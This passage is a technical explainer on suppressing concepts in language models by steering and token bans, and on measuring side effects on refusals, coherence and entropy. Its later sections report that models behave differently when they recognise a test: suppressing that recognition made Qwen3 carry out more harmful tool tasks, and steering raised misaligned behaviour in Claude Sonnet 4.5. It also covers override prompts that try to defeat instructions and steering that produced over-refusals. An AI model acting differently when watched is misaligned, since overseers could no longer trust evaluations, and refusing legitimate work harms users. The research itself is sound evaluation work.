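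To choose a strength, the tester runs a few prompts at a range of strengths and scores the replies on whether they avoid the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept on ten prompts. They used five of the prompts to pick the best strength and reported its score on the other five. Without this split, the reported score would partly reflect luck in the choice of strength.

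They also found that, for every steering method, instruction following got steadily worse as strength increased. The best strength is therefore usually the lowest one that removes enough of the concept.

### When steering is the same as a logit bias

At the end of its computation, a model rescales the last layer's activations, a step called the final normalization, and multiplies them by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits, z = W h. If the hook subtracts a v after the normalization, the logits become

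z′ = W (h − a v) = W h − a W v

W v is a fixed list of numbers, one for each token, so the logit of token i changes by −a (Wᵢ·v) at every step, regardless of the text. Here Wᵢ is the token's row of W. This is a logit bias on the whole vocabulary and behaves like any other. If it is small, it has the least effect where the model is most certain of the word.

Using the direction v to set the biases can penalize related words that a hand-written list would miss. "Ocean", "surf" and the German "Meer" all get a penalty if their rows point the same way as v. But like any fixed bias, the penalty on "waves" is the same in a sentence about a woman greeting her friends as in one about the sea.

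Projecting out the concept direction v at this point instead changes token i's logit by −(h·v)(Wᵢ·v). The pattern of penalties across the vocabulary stays fixed, but the penalties grow when the current activations h point more strongly toward the concept. This partly corrects the weakness of a mild bias.

A change made before the final normalization has no fixed effect on the logits. If it is made just before that step, the same subtraction moves the logits less when the whole vector is large, because normalization rescales the vector according to its size. If it is made in a middle layer, the remaining layers process the altered vector in the context of the rest of the text, and attention carries the alteration to later tokens. The same subtraction could then lower the logit for "waves" in a description of a beach but not where the word means a greeting. This dependence on context is the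 main reason to steer in a middle layer instead of editing logits, although it also makes the result harder to predict.

### Why subtraction promotes unrelated words

Subtracting a positive multiple of v raises the logits of tokens whose rows Wᵢ point away from v (Wᵢ·v < 0). The tokens with the most negative Wᵢ·v gain the most, even if they don't fit the sentence.

The table reuses the example "The sand sloped gently down to the", with the same four logits. The values of Wᵢ·v are invented, and the strength a is 2.

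| Next token | Wᵢ·v | Probability before | After subtraction | After gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sea" | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| " water" | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| " rocks" | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| " road" | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Subtraction makes "road" the most likely word, although the model had assigned it a low probability. A hard ban on "sea" would have raised that probability only to 0.05.

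In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in Steerling-8B, which they trained with a library of more than 33,000 labeled concepts. Each concept has its own vector inside the model, so nobody has to estimate its direction after training. When they subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, the logits of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose.

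Their remedy is to keep only the positive values of Wᵢ·v:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ − s max(Wᵢ·v, 0)

Here s is the strength. Tokens that point toward the concept get the same penalty as before, and all others keep their logits. In the last column of the table, "road" still rises to 0.12 because the probability taken from "sea" and "water" is redistributed to other tokens, but it remains about a quarter as likely as "rocks", as it was in the unmodified model.

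Madsen and colleagues combine this gated penalty with ordinary subtraction in a chosen hidden layer and every layer above it. This subtraction has no gate, so it could still promote unrelated words. Their evidence for the gate is an illustration with one concept, and it is unclear how much cleaner the resulting text is.

They set the strength in the hidden layers by dividing a fixed target by the largest value of Wᵢ·v across the vocabulary, because equal amounts of different vectors can move the logits by different amounts. In the beach example, a target of 3 and a largest value of 1.5 give a strength of 2.

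Steerling-8B fills in blocks of masked tokens rather than writing strictly one token at a time, but the gate depends only on the last multiplication by W, which ordinary models also have. However, W matches the last layer's activations, and a direction v from a middle layer may not line up with it. A user can check this by listing the tokens with the highest values of Wᵢ·v. If these are not words for the sea, the gate would penalize the wrong words.

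### AxBench and what has changed since

AxBench is the main benchmark for comparing steering with an instruction. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of SAE features, in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request. Each reply got the same kind of combined score, from 0 to 2, as in the suppression tests above, but earned points for including the concept.

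They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text. The table shows averages over the four layers. For detection, the first row gives the result for a judge model that was asked whether the concept is present.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
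| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The instruction beat every steering method. More surprisingly, the linear classifier detected concepts as well as any method but was almost useless for steering, where it ranked last. A classifier's accuracy is therefore not evidence that subtracting its direction will suppress the concept.

The researchers acknowledge that bad labels partly explain the poor result for SAE features. If a feature labeled "the sea" actually responds to the token "sea" in some narrow context, steering with it would not produce text about the sea. The test also measured only how well methods add a concept. Removing one could be easier, because there are many ways to write a reply that avoids the subject.

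Trained vectors have since improved. Several of the same researchers developed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which produced the steering scores in the earlier comparison with an instruction. For adding concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a RePS vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for the best single vector in AxBench and 1.075 for the instruction. RePS scored higher than the instruction at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B (0.756 to 0.698) but lower on Gemma-3-27B (1.269 to 1.547).

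*On representation steering* (Wu, July 2025) concluded that steering methods had narrowed the gap with prompting on AxBench but still lagged behind. Wu also argued against claims that steering is worthwhile because it takes little computation. He estimated that in a 4,096-token conversation, a 100-token instruction adds about 0.06% to the computation per token and a steering vector adds about 0.0002%, both negligible amounts.

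Herbster and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it, a difference they attribute to noise. They measured one reply at a time, so the timings might differ on a server that handles many users at once.

Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor result in AxBench to the texts used to find the directions and to the choice of layer. The mixed authorship of the AxBench texts makes this plausible. But Herbster and colleagues did not rerun AxBench or compare steering to an added instruction, so their results do not overturn AxBench's ranking.

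### Training a vector to suppress

RePS trains one vector for both adding and removing a concept. Each training example contains a prompt, a reply with the concept and a reply without it. When the software adds the vector at a random strength, the reply with the concept should become the more likely of the two. When it applies the one-sided projection instead, the plain reply should become more likely. The quantity that training minimizes is

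−ln σ(Δ⁺) − ln σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ⁺ is the average log probability per token of the reply with the concept minus that of the plain reply, with the vector added. Δ⁻ is the same comparison in reverse, with the direction projected out. The preferred reply counts for more if the unmodified model considers it much less likely than the other. The older training method had only one aim, making the text with the concept more probable.

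To test suppression, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite general requests so that they called for the concept. They then subtracted the vector while the model replied. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction to avoid the concept and placed it before the request. The table gives the combined scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model and layer | Instruction | Vector, older training | Vector, RePS |
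|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

RePS helped only on the two Gemma-3 models. On Gemma-2, a vector trained only to add the concept suppressed it at least as well. Suppression worked much better at the lower layer in both Gemma-2 models, but the comparison is imperfect because the concepts also differed between layers.

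No method came close to 2, perhaps partly because of the test's design. If a request calls for the concept, a reply that avoids it may lose points for not following the instruction. The scores also can't be converted into suppression rates, so a user can't tell from them how often the concept would still appear.

Steering did better in the test with 20 rule-like concepts, where users told the model to ignore its instructions. Software, rather than a judge model, checked whether the replies followed the rules.

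| Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the request | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the request | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, older training | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

An instruction and a prompt that contradicts it are both text in the model's input, and the model can follow only one of them. The researchers observe that models that are better at following instructions are also more likely to follow the contradicting prompt. However, a prompt cannot switch off the hook that applies a steering vector. With only 20 rules, the gap between the two kinds of vector may be due to chance, but the gap between steering and the instruction is too large to dismiss as chance.

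The researchers also tried long prompts containing many examples of replies that broke the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, steering clearly beat an instruction at the start of the prompt, but an instruction placed after the request did about as well as steering. The best position for an instruction therefore depends on how users try to get around it. One drawback of putting the instruction at the end is that the model sometimes revealed the instruction's text in its reply.

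### How often a steered model returns to the topic

Steering may fail to control the whole reply even when no prompt can switch off the hook that applies it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers asked five models to explain ordinary tasks while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature. They set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100, compared with around 90 for unsteered answers.

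Sometimes the model interrupted itself and started again. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered toward body positions and asked how to calculate a probability, it wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an answer about probability that scored 75, though that answer still contained an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all replies. For the four smaller models, the last attempt was better in less than 1% of replies. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered replies.

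The researchers' prefilling control shows that off-topic text in a reply is enough to trigger a restart, which suggests a simpler explanation than the model detecting interference with its activations. They placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies at the start of new replies and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched set of steered replies. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, against about half under steering, so steering makes a successful correction less likely.

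To test what happens after a restart, the researchers ran a second control in which the model continued from different openings with steering still on. They scored only the continuation, which averaged 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after a clean passage on the right topic, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text in the reply thus weakens the effect of steering. The researchers can't yet explain why the model's own correction weakens it more than other on-topic text of the same length.

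These experiments pushed models toward a strange topic rather than suppressing one. The closest equivalent for suppression is a user asking about the sea while the hook removes that concept from the activations. The reply may drift away from the question, and the model may then correct itself by bringing the sea back. If on-topic text has the same effect here as in the experiments, one early mention of the sea would also make later ones harder to suppress.

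The 3.8% is a low estimate of how often models recover, because the judge counted only explicit restarts and would have missed replies that drifted back without comment. The rate was highest at a steering strength slightly below the one the researchers had chosen, since stronger steering produced repetitive text from which the model could not recover.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. A steered model's prompt is therefore worth checking for such instructions. Setting 26 SAE features linked to self-correction to zero reduced the rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a small gain for a complicated intervention.

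### Coherence and length as the strength increases

To study how steering affects the text itself, Herbster and colleagues instructed a model in its system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it toward honesty or compassion. Steering toward honesty is the same operation as steering away from dishonesty, with the sign of v reversed. However, their results concern traits of a whole reply and may not apply to a topic like the sea.

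Besides adding a fixed vector, they tested two rules that use the classifier's threshold to leave some tokens alone. Rewritten for suppression, both act only on tokens for which h·v is above a threshold m. The target rule moves those tokens to a chosen value of h·v. The mirror rule moves them to the other side of the threshold:

h′ = h − 2α (h·v − m) v, if h·v > m

With α = 1, a token above the threshold moves to the same distance below it. In the two-number example, a threshold halfway between the averages is 3.9. The token at 7 moves to 0.8, close to the average for clean text, and the other two tokens do not move.

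A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100, with coherence scored separately from the trait. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B with steering on all tokens:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
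| Bad prompt, target rule | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Steering reversed most of the effect of the bad prompt and reduced coherence only slightly. But the researchers selected these settings from those that kept at least 90% of the coherence under the good prompt, so the table doesn't show how incoherent the text becomes at other settings. Compassion steering with the fixed vector severely reduced coherence at high strengths in layers above 30. With the two threshold rules, the text stayed coherent across a wider range of layers and strengths.

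The only sharp change in length was on Llama, where the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 as the researchers increased the strength of the fixed compassion vector. Replies were capped at 1,024 tokens, so many were probably cut off. The threshold rules kept replies no longer than those under the good prompt. Honesty steering barely changed the length, and the fixed vector did not lengthen Qwen's replies. A sudden rise in length is therefore a useful warning that the strength is too high, but a stable length does not show that the text is sound.

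Steering can also damage knowledge unrelated to the target concept. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, unsteered Llama answered 82.2% of questions correctly. Under honesty steering, accuracy fell to about 69% with the fixed vector and 65.8% with the target rule, but only to 78.9% with the mirror rule. Stronger versions of the fixed compassion vector reduced accuracy to below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

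The target rule did badly because many tokens in ordinary exam questions fell on the dishonest side of the threshold, and it moved each of them a long way. The mirror rule moved them less because they were close to the threshold. A tester should run unrelated prompts and count how many tokens the rule changes before relying on a threshold.

Steering can also make individual replies more repetitive as a conversation goes on. In ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under the fixed compassion vector. It rose less with the target rule and stayed stable with the mirror rule. A steering strength that looks safe in tests of single replies may therefore be too high for a long conversation.

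## Checking the effect on refusals

Suppressing a concept can change how often a model refuses requests, even when the concept is unrelated to safety. A token ban can do this because refusals often begin with a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". For example, the words that Yu and colleagues banned in reasoning models included "I".

Steering can change refusals because refusals depend partly on identifiable directions in the activations. If r is a unit vector that represents refusal, subtracting the steering vector v, scaled by a, from the activations changes their dot product with r by −a(v·r). With a = 5 and v·r = 0.2, the dot product falls by 1. A tester can calculate v·r before steering, but a value near zero at one layer does not rule out an effect in later layers.

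Refusals also depend on how the model interprets the situation. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B harmful requests. It refused 35% of the time when its reasoning contained no remark about being tested, and 80% of the time when its reasoning contained a remark that the user was testing its limits.

Interventions can weaken refusals as well as strengthen them, so a tester should measure refusals for any method of suppression.

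### Scoring a refusal

The quickest way to count refusals is to search replies for stock phrases. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this in *Always Refuse* and used a separate classifier to mark harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 41.3% of their prompts and produced harmful content for 51.9%. At least 6.8% of replies therefore contained neither a stock refusal nor harmful content.

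A phrase match can also count a harmful reply as a refusal. In the study by Zhuang and Aranguri, some replies opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Their judge model scored these as compliance, along with replies that expressed concern but included harmful details. It scored replies that offered only safe alternatives as refusals, whatever their wording.

A judge that can answer only "refused" or "complied" has no good label for broken text, and a meaningless reply to a harmful request is not compliance. The judge in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) has a third label for severe repetition, incoherence or the absence of any meaningful answer.

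Suppose a tester bans a list of words that includes "I" and runs 200 harmful prompts. The counts here are invented.

| Replies to 200 harmful prompts | Unmodified | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase match: stock refusal found | 150 | 40 |
| Judge: refused | 156 | 150 |
| Judge: gave harmful content | 40 | 38 |
| Judge: broken text | 4 | 12 |

Phrase matching suggests that refusals fell from 75% to 20%. According to the judge, they fell only from 78% to 75%, and the model gave harmful content slightly less often. In most cases where a stock phrase disappeared, the model still refused in other words, such as "This request is dangerous, so no instructions will follow." A drop in stock phrases therefore doesn't prove that the model complied.

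Judges make mistakes too, so the hand-labeled replies that a tester uses to correct the judge's rates should include refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri report human checks of their judge's labels for evaluation awareness, but not of its labels for refusal.

Refusals should be scored separately on harmful and harmless prompts, because a refusal is usually right for the first and wrong for the second. The harmless set should include requests that look dangerous but are not, since a model is most likely to refuse those by mistake. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompts, so only rates measured on the same prompts are comparable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 45.1% of the harmful prompts with a disguised purpose used by Borah and colleagues, but 76.2% of the harmful prompts in the next study.

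### Steering toward refusal only when a condition is met

Adding a refusal direction to every token makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the example of a small Qwen model that, when steered this way, declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method adds the direction only if the prompt meets a condition:

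h′ = h + f α v

Here v is the refusal direction, α is the strength, and f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

To find v, the researchers paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 refusal openings and 100 openings of compliant replies. They took the direction that best separated the activations on the two kinds of opening. They found a second direction, c, in the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. The software measures how closely the activations on a new prompt align with c and compares the result with a threshold. A search over the training prompts sets the threshold, the layer, and whether f is 1 above or below the threshold.

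The researchers tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to find the directions.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

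The increase in false refusals looks small, but its importance depends on how many requests are harmful. At these rates, if 10 in every 1,000 requests to Hermes were harmful, steering would make it refuse about six more harmful requests and 14 more harmless ones.

The harmless prompts were also easy. They came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that also supplied the harmless training prompts, so the condition may partly detect the style of that collection. The test does not measure how often the method would refuse an innocent question about a dangerous subject. A model can also answer incorrectly when it doesn't refuse. With the condition in place, the small Qwen model did answer the question about the euro, but the first "country" it named was the European Union.

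Conditions can also be narrower than "harmful". Lee and colleagues found separate directions for hate speech, sexual content, legal opinions, health advice and crime planning, and combined them into rules such as "refuse if the prompt concerns hate speech or legal opinions". Reversing the comparison can make a health assistant refuse everything except health questions. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the others; hate speech, for example, was easier to separate than legal opinions.

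The researchers note that a condition can control other kinds of steering, which could reduce over-suppression. In the beach example, a hook could remove the sea direction by default but leave it in place when the user asks what causes the tides.

### Steering only the first tokens

The opening of a reply strongly affects whether it is a refusal, so Borah and colleagues steered only the first few decoding steps. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layer-20 activations at the start of its reply, separately for about 3,900 safe prompts and about 3,900 unsafe ones, and added the difference between the two averages during the first k steps.

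They compared this with an added instruction to act responsibly and avoid harmful content. The test used 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written in the same evasive style.

| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction | 49.9% | 6.7% |
| Steering in the first steps | 68.6% | 7.1% |

The paper's headline figure is a 52% relative improvement in the refusal rate, from 41.3% to 62.8%. This figure pools both sets of prompts, so it also counts additional false refusals as an improvement. Steering still does better than the instruction when the rates for the two sets are compared separately. The share of all replies with harmful content also fell, from 51.9% to 31.3%, so steering changed the content of the replies as well as their wording.

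False refusals rose by about four prompts out of 210, too few to say whether steering caused the increase. Some refusals of "harmful" prompts may also be mistakes. The paper's example of a success is a refusal to write a novel about a fictional president with a drug addiction, a request many readers would consider legitimate.

The two-page paper does not give k or the steering strength. It also does not compare early steering with steering throughout the reply, so the results do not show that limiting the intervention to the first steps helped.

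### Different kinds of refusal

A model may refuse because of its safety training or because an operator has told it to. Wang and colleagues studied how many directions it takes to control each kind of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For safety refusals, they compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For general refusals, they used 200 pairs of replies to harmless questions, one declining and one agreeing to help. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set, using three techniques, and tested whether the directions could both produce and prevent refusals. A reply counted as a success only if it was also coherent, so stopping a refusal by producing nonsense did not count.

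One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and adding more helped little. More than one direction worked on its own, which suggests that safety refusals do not depend on a single unique vector. Even five directions could not reliably control general refusals. In Llama they had little effect on refusals caused by an instruction, and in Qwen they damaged the text. The directions found from safety refusals also had little effect on general refusals.

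The evidence is limited to two small models and 50 prompts per test, and a method that finds five poor directions could fail even if one good direction exists. Still, if an assistant must decline legal questions under its operator's instructions, a tester cannot infer from a stable safety score that those refusals are unchanged, so each kind of refusal needs its own test prompts.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

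Researchers suppress evaluation awareness to find out whether it inflates a model's refusal rate in tests. The result is informative only if the suppression does not change refusals in some other way.

Hua, Qin and colleagues built a steering vector for this purpose in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2025). According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the vector is the average difference in activations across 16 pairs of system prompts, where one prompt in each pair describes real use and the other describes an evaluation. A pair might differ only in whether the model is "talking to a real user" or "an AI evaluator".

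Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, instead used a judge model to mark two kinds of passages in the models' own reasoning: passages about whether the user was testing the model, and passages that dealt only with the task. A linear classifier separated the activations on the two sets with 93% to 95% accuracy. The researchers then used the classifier's direction to edit some of the model's weights, which is not strictly an intervention at decoding time but has the same aim.

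They first asked a judge whether the edited models carried out harmful requests, and found no clear change. They then wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required the model to call a tool. One version in each pair named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an invented one, such as "Test University". They counted a task as carried out if the tool call was not empty. The table also shows how often the models remarked on being tested when given 100 prompts from HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

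| Model and edit | Remarks about a test | Tasks carried out, real name | Tasks carried out, invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, unmodified | 22.9% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B, away from awareness | 0.0% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| QwQ-32B, toward awareness | 54.7% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, unmodified | 13.0% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, away from awareness | 0.0% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, toward awareness | 64.2% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
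| Distill-Qwen-32B, unmodified | 7.1% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, away from awareness | 0.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, toward awareness | 19.1% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

Suppression eliminated the remarks in all three models, but QwQ then carried out fewer harmful tasks while Qwen3 carried out about twice as many. The unmodified models were also more likely to act when the institution was obviously invented, so signs of a test do not always make a model more cautious.

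Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that awareness of being tested had been restraining Qwen3. If that were the whole explanation, pushing the model toward awareness should have made it more cautious, but the model carried out slightly more tasks. Perhaps the direction also represents refusal. The passages marked as aware included sentences such as "I should stay firm and refuse", and Qwen3 had carried out 14.5% of the tasks that those passages came from, compared with 46.1% of the tasks that the other passages came from. Pushing the model away from awareness may therefore have also pushed it away from refusing. This does not explain QwQ, which had a similar imbalance but became more cautious.

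To help separate these explanations, the tester could apply an unrelated direction at the same strength as a control and see whether refusals change as much. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a study by Read and colleagues in which unrelated control vectors matched the effect of vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness. They also cite evidence that directions for evaluation awareness overlap with directions for the user's intent. If so, the same steering could change the model's assessment of a request's harmfulness.

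### What the model thinks the test is for

Zhuang and Aranguri found that refusal rates among replies that mention a test vary greatly with the test's supposed purpose. They chose 55 harmful prompts that often drew such remarks from Qwen3-32B and sampled 500 replies to each. A judge sorted the remarks into those about capabilities, such as whether the model can follow instructions, and those about safety, such as whether it will refuse.

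| Remark in the unsteered model's reasoning | Replies | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% |

They then used the vector from Hua and colleagues to steer the model toward and away from evaluation awareness. The next table compares compliance after the two main kinds of remark, giving each prompt equal weight.

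| Condition | Complied, capabilities remark | Complied, safety remark | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.3% | 25.2% | 32.1 |
| Away from awareness | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.6 |
| Toward awareness | 71.3% | 25.8% | 45.5 |

The gap appears in every condition, but its size under suppression is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 38.8 points. Steering away from awareness left only 40 prompts with any remarks to compare.

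Suppression also changed the mix of remarks. The share about capabilities alone fell from 28.9% to 18.7%, while the share about an unspecified test rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. Safety remarks and unspecified ones together rose from 62% to 80% of all remarks. In the unsteered model, refusal rates were high when either kind appeared. Readers can therefore infer little about an intervention's effect on refusals from the share of remarks it removed.

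These comparisons are correlational, since a request with strict formatting rules may lead to both a remark about instructions and a more compliant reply. To test for a causal effect, the researchers took one reply without a remark for each of 52 prompts. They cut its reasoning at a random sentence, inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, the user might be testing", and let the model continue 50 times.

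| End of the inserted sentence | Kind | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | Capabilities | 48.8% |
| "if I follow their instructions" | Capabilities | 53.0% |
| "me" | Unspecified | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | Safety | 60.4% |
| "if I can generate such content" | Capabilities | 61.6% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | Safety | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | Safety | 70.7% |

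Ten of the 11 capabilities and safety sentences tested moved refusals in the expected direction relative to "me". The largest difference between two sentences was 21.9 points. But "my ability to refuse" practically suggests refusing, and only three of the six safety sentences had an effect clearly distinguishable from that of "me". A repeat on another open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern.

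All the inserted sentences, including those about capabilities, led to a higher refusal rate than the 42.3% among the original replies. It is hard to know how much of that rise comes from mentioning a test, because the 42.3% is based on one reply per prompt and the experiment had no neutral inserted sentence for comparison.

### Does removing the remark remove the recognition?

Banning words such as "test" and "evaluation" can keep remarks about a test out of a model's reasoning, but the model may still respond to the signs that prompted them. In another experiment, Zhuang and Aranguri cut Qwen3's reasoning just before a remark about a test and let the model continue. It made a similar remark in about two-thirds of cases, often in the very next sentence. The prompt and the earlier reasoning apparently make such a remark likely even after one has been deleted.

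Aranguri, who works at the AI company Goodfire, reached a similar conclusion by measuring probabilities. At each sentence break in the reasoning, he calculated the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next. The probability was nearly the same in replies that mentioned a test and replies that didn't. Whether a reply mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variation in its highest probability, while whether any reply to the same prompt mentioned one explained 24.9%. When a prompt looks suspicious, whether a particular reply mentions a test is therefore mostly chance.

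This measurement could also show whether a token ban has done more than remove words. The tester would calculate the probability of the sentence from the logits before applying the ban. If that probability is as high as in the unmodified model, the model still tends to make the remark.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for recognition of being tested in the activations of six open models. Using the same 16 pairs of prompts as Hua and colleagues, it found a direction in each model that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The strength of this signal barely predicted whether the model would remark on a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most models it was no better than for a random direction.

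Remarks were rare, which limited how high the correlation could be. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, only 5.3% of replies scored above zero for awareness. Even a signal that ranked all of those replies above the rest would have reached a correlation of only about 0.39. The signal may also reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary messages. Steering toward the evaluation side raised awareness scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way could not lower them much, because they were already close to zero.

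Some evidence, however, suggests that the remark itself affects behavior. Aranguri cites his earlier work with Bloom, which found that such sentences in the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a large open model, caused more refusals. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives mixed evidence. It trained a model to behave differently in tests, then steered the model's sense of whether it was being tested. The behavior changed without a matching increase in remarks, but making the remark reinforced the change. The experiment shows that silent recognition can affect behavior, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because this model was trained to act this way.

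Results from ordinary models suggest that signs of an evaluation in the prompt can change how often a model refuses, even when its reasoning doesn't mention the evaluation. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that such signs raised refusals in one model and lowered them in another. This is one person's work and needs replication.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against features for fake or suspicious content reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behavior. The increase could mean that recognizing tests had been improving the model's behavior, or that the features had helped it notice harmful requests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering Kimi K2.5 along a direction for fiction versus reality changed both awareness and harmfulness.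 Steering along another direction raised awareness at some strengths and lowered it at others, but reduced harm at every strength, so the change in awareness alone cannot explain the reduction in harm.

A tester can reduce this uncertainty by changing the prompts as well as the model. The same study found that removing instructions to reflect on the situation from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Suppose the unmodified model refuses 70% of a set of harmful requests with those instructions and 50% without them. If suppression works as intended, the rate with the instructions should fall to about 50%, and the rate without them should stay at about 50%. If both rates fall by 20 points, the intervention has probably weakened refusals directly.

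## Measuring the effect on output entropy

Suppression can change the entropy of a model's next-token distribution even when the reply reads normally. If entropy rises, the sampler draws unlikely tokens more often and replies to the same prompt vary more; if it falls, the replies become more alike.

A ban changes the probabilities directly at the step where it blocks a token. It can also change them at later steps, because the model is then continuing from a word it would probably not have written otherwise. The size of the direct change can be calculated, but measuring the later changes requires experiments.

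### The step where a token is blocked

Suppose a hard ban covers tokens with a total probability of m. The ban divides every other token's probability by 1 − m, so pᵢ becomes qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − m). The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one:

KL = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For every allowed token, qᵢ / pᵢ equals 1 / (1 − m), and the qᵢ add up to one, so

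KL = −ln(1 − m)

Banning a token with a probability of 0.05 therefore costs 0.05 nats, and banning one with a probability of 0.90 costs 2.30.

Setting the banned tokens' probabilities to zero and renormalizing gives the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution p of any method that excludes those tokens. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves this for replies that must fit a set format. Let q be the renormalized distribution and m the total probability p gives to the banned tokens. For any distribution r that gives those tokens zero probability, the KL divergence from p equals the KL divergence from q plus −ln(1 − m). The KL divergence from q is never negative and is zero when r equals q, so the total is smallest there.

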